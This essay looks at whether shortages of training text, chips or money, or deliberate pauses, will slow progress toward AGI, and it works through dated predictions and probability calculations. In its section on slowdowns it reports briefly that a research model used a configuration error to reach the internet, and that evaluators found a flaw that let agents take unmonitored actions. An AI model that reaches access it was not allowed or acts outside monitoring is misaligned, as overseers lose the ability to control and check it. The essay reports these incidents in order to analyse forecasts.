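To estimate the supply of high-quality text, the researchers counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, then allowed for other good sources. Their figures imply very roughly 3 to 23 trillion words. By 2024 the largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, or 8 trillion words, which is within that range, so the predicted exhaustion date may have been about right.

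But the researchers' forecast was much less gloomy than the exhaustion date alone would suggest. After polling some of their own team, they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They reasoned that nobody had tried very hard to use this kind of data efficiently because nobody had ever been short of it.

The team moved its date in 2024, when it revised the paper behind it, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked collections, so the old category of "high-quality" text had been too narrow. Developers had also learned to train on the same text several times (Fortune, 2024).

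Epoch AI's new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds more than 400 trillion tokens. Only 10–40% of the text is good enough to use, but training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much new text. Epoch AI put the effective total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

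Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 10 × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion in 2028, the paper's median date for using up the supply. The full range was 2026 to 2032, or a year or two earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Training a model efficiently on all the text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as the largest training run with a known estimate.

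Opinions differed on how much a data shortage would matter. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, told the Associated Press that there was "a serious bottleneck here", because developers who ran short of data could no longer scale up their models efficiently. Dario Amodei had estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data. The revised paper concluded that developers would probably overcome the shortage. It noted that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about 2.5-fold a year. If most of that gain came from models learning more from each page, it would roughly offset the growth in demand for text, but nobody knew how much of the gain came from this.

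### The plateau of late 2024

In November 2024 the predicted slowdown seemed to have begun. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral described disappointing new models at three leading companies. OpenAI's Orion did poorly on programming questions unlike those it had trained on, partly because it had too little code to learn from. Google's next Gemini model fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. The Decoder, citing The Information, also reported that OpenAI researchers blamed a shortage of good training data.

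Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of larger models, said gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). A month later he told a conference that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet" (quoted in Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Bloomberg that the "AGI bubble" was bursting a little.

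Some of this pessimism went further than the evidence. Sutskever was predicting a change of method, with agents and synthetic data (text that AI writes for training) to follow. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank CFG, similarly argues that pre-training is only one part of developing AI. Amodei said that scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" but that he would bet on them continuing.

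OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which needs much less human writing than pre-training because the model learns from its own successful attempts at problems. Giving the model longer to think also helped. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had once improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

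Progress sped up after o1, and pre-training kept improving models too. Todd predicted in March 2025 that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agent software would all continue to bring gains through 2028. In October 2026, he found that so far they had.

### Can synthetic text replace the missing text?

Developers can also ask a model to write new text for pre-training, but this is riskier than reinforcement learning because there is often no correct answer to check the text against. Suppose one web page in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 100,000 pages with the same frequencies. There is a 90% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case a model trained only on those pages would never learn about it. If developers repeat this for several generations, the models lose more and more of the unusual material, which researchers call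 model collapse.

One solution is to have a model rewrite real pages instead of inventing new ones. Developers normally throw away much of the text on the web because it is badly written or repetitive. *RePro* (2025) describes a model trained to rewrite such text, with rewards for improving its quality and staying faithful to the original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) adds a reward for text that the model being trained on it can still learn from, so developers can keep getting useful new text from the same pages.

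These methods extend the supply of text but don't remove the limit. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on a fixed amount of text began to memorise it. To prevent this, researchers had to apply a standard technique about 30 times more strongly than usual. The work warns that the largest future models could be badly undertrained for lack of data. Data Stewards' commentary on Stanford's annual AI Index report likewise notes that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training but doesn't produce better models than high-quality real text alone.

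The shortage of text was real, but it was a mistake to infer that AI progress would slow, at least up to 2026. On the four tests, the argument was strong on quantity and roughly right on timing. It failed because progress depended less on new text than many people assumed, and because the first workaround, reinforcement learning, was cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, probably spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning of its first widely used reasoning model.

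Using reinforcement learning to work around the shortage of human text had a less visible drawback, because it works best on tasks that a computer can check. If human text was a better source of general judgement, the shortage may have slowed progress towards AGI even while benchmark scores rose faster. We can't observe how capable models would be with ten times as much good text.

### Other dated predictions

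The text shortage is the best documented case, but forecasters have made other predictions that can be compared with events.

| Prediction | Made in | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use up high-quality text before 2026, which might slow progress | 2022 | They probably used up the books, papers and code, but progress sped up |
| Developers use up all suitable public text between 2026 and 2032 | 2024 | Too early to judge |
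| Most of the economy continues much as normal for a while, despite better AI | March 2025 | Held |
| Longer lead times delay OpenAI's first $1 trillion of computing from 2030 to 2035 | 2025 | Not yet due; no slowdown so far |
| A shortage of chips for longer thinking slows progress in 2026 | Late 2025 | Failed |

The prediction about chips failed in much the same way as the one about text. Chips were scarce, but developers found ways to get more out of each minute of computing time.

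Todd's prediction about the economy held. He expected regulation, unreliable systems, old habits and the lack of a physical body to delay AI's effects on most jobs. A few rich companies could solve the text problem by themselves, but wide adoption requires millions of other firms, professionals and officials to change what they do, so bottlenecks that AI companies can't remove on their own probably deserve more weight. Still, the prediction was fairly easy to get right, because large economies seldom change much in 18 months.

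It is too early to judge Epoch AI's prediction about lead times. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than the prediction assumed, which counts somewhat against it. But Epoch AI had warned that developers could hide a slowdown for a year or two by giving a larger share of their chips to training. Training runs could then keep growing fivefold a year while the total number of chips grew more slowly.

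A handful of predictions is too small a sample to calculate a failure rate, and the failed ones are easier to remember because commentators enjoy quoting them. Still, the record suggests more scepticism about claims that progress will soon stop than about claims that one input will soon run short.

### Reasons for giving bottlenecks little or much weight

People who discount bottleneck arguments point to incentives. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, and anyone who finds more of it or learns to do without it can make a lot of money. Memory makers are building new factories for this reason. A forecaster can usually see the shortage before the workaround, because the shortage appears in current data while the workaround may still be only an idea. Forecasts that consider only known workarounds therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

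Defenders of AGI forecasts complain that sceptics name a new obstacle each time an old one falls. Sceptics pointed first to a shortage of training text, then to the plateau in pre-training, then to the chips models need for reasoning, and then to the messiness of real jobs. If each argument sounded convincing at the time, the next one deserves some suspicion. But different people raised these objections, and a new obstacle isn't less real because someone else was wrong about an earlier one. The complaint is fair only against a person who keeps naming new obstacles without becoming less confident.

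However, growth in physical inputs always ends, and capital expenditure can't keep rising by 77% a year. This argument is correct but doesn't show when the growth will end, so it matters mostly for forecasts that put AGI late.

A better reason for caution is that companies can use several recent workarounds only once. They kept growth going by diverting memory from phones, ending share buybacks and expanding reinforcement learning while it was still cheap, all of which use up reserves. If several reserves run out around the same time, growth could slow more suddenly than the past trend suggests.

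Past success also says less about a long series of obstacles than about the next one. As an invented example, suppose developers have overcome three obstacles out of three and must overcome four more to reach AGI. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a 4/5 chance for the next obstacle. The chance of overcoming all four is

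4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 50%.

The fractions rise because each success makes the next more likely. A forecaster who knows something about the particular obstacles should use that knowledge instead, but the example shows how a perfect record can justify both confidence about next year and doubt about AGI.

Some obstacles also become visible only when developers reach them. Few people worried about whether AI could learn on the job when it could barely complete a five-minute task. We should expect more obstacles and workarounds that nobody has named yet. A trend that covers several years already reflects the effects of both. It has continued through the shortage of text, the rush for chips in 2023 and many problems that outsiders never heard about. A bottleneck should therefore change a forecast based on such a trend only if it is worse than the earlier ones.

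### How much a bottleneck changes the probability

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose AGI by 2030 has a probability of 0.6 if no limit binds before then and 0.2 if one does. With a 0.3 chance of a binding limit, the total probability is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

If a new argument doubles the chance of a limit to 0.6, the total falls to

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36.

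The forecaster now thinks a limit is more likely than not, but the probability of AGI by 2030 has fallen by only 12 percentage points because the old forecast already included some chance of a limit and the new one still includes some chance of AGI.

The size of the change also depends on how much the limit would reduce the chance of AGI by 2030. If a cheap workaround exists, that chance might still be 0.5 when the limit binds. Doubling the probability of the limit then lowers the overall probability of AGI by 2030 only from 0.57 to 0.54. If no workaround is possible and the limit rules out AGI by then, the overall probability falls from 0.42 to 0.24. Arguments about whether a shortage will happen may therefore matter less than arguments about how large its effect would be.

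Several bottlenecks are harder to account for than one, because their combined effect depends on how likely they are to occur together. Suppose a chip shortage and a shortage of money each have a 0.3 chance of binding before 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one binds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If they always occur together, it is only 0.3. If either shortage alone lowers the probability of AGI by 2030 as much as both would, that probability is about 0.40 when they are independent and 0.48 when they always occur together.

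Real bottlenecks can make each other more likely or less likely. A fall in share prices could leave developers short of money and also discourage chipmakers from building factories, so the two shortages might occur together. But developers short of money would also need fewer chips, which would ease the chip shortage. A forecaster who lists five obstacles, gives each a 30% chance of limiting progress, and treats them as independent will find an 83% chance that at least one does, in large part because the list is long.

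When two bottlenecks delay a project at the same time, the longer delay determines how late it finishes. If memory arrives two years late and power arrives 18 months late, the data centre opens two years late, not three and a half, because the company can wait for both at once. The delays add up only if work on one problem can't start until someone has solved the other.

### Deliberate slowdowns

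Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose, a possibility many forecasts leave out. The AI Futures Project, for example, stated its August 2026 forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Readers who want an unconditional date have to account for deliberate slowdowns themselves.

The pauses in AI training in 2026 were short. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Associated Press had reported the pause on about 25 September, so it lasted roughly a week. In August OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement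 learning for two weeks, Axios reported, and Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks.

A single pause of this length hardly affects a forecast. Frequent pauses would matter more, because they would slow every later step. If developers had to stop for three weeks in every 13, work that would have taken 28 months would take about 36. More incidents seem likely. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this.

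The number of companies that pause also matters. Suppose the leading developer stops for three months while a rival is one month behind. If the rival keeps working at the same pace, the first AGI arrives only one month later than it otherwise would have. A lasting delay requires an agreement among all the leaders or a rule that binds them.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. Evaluators may cause pauses by finding problems, but companies can let evaluators in without slowing down.

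Governments had not imposed a slowdown by the autumn. Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and in September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but did not agree to limit training. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

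These positions could change quickly after a serious accident, or if many voters lost their jobs. They could also shift further against a slowdown if one government feared losing a race. A forecaster should therefore give a substantial slowdown before 2030 a probability well above zero, but little that happened in 2026 suggests it is the most likely outcome.

A forecaster can include a slowdown using the same calculation as for any other bottleneck. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2030 is the invented figure of 0.48 without a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would halve that probability. The total probability is then 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.42.

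But governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly and frightening people. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.8 in the fast half of possible futures and 0.16 in the slow half, which still averages 0.48, and that a slowdown halves the probability wherever it happens. If slowdowns have a 25% chance in both fast and slow futures, the average falls to 0.42. If they happen in half of the fast futures and none of the slow ones, their overall chance is still 25%, but the average falls to 0.38 because they occur where AGI by 2030 was most likely.

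Forecasts can also help cause a slowdown. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its forecast for 2027 and a proposal for AI companies to disclose how they use their compute in a way that outsiders can verify. Eight days later it published a plan for "pacing the frontier" by reallocating compute. If governments or companies followed such a plan because the forecast alarmed them, AGI would arrive later than the group predicted, even if the group had judged the technology correctly.

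Some forecasts don't need this correction. The Metaculus and LEAP questions are about when something will actually happen, so careful respondents should already have allowed for pauses, laws and treaties.
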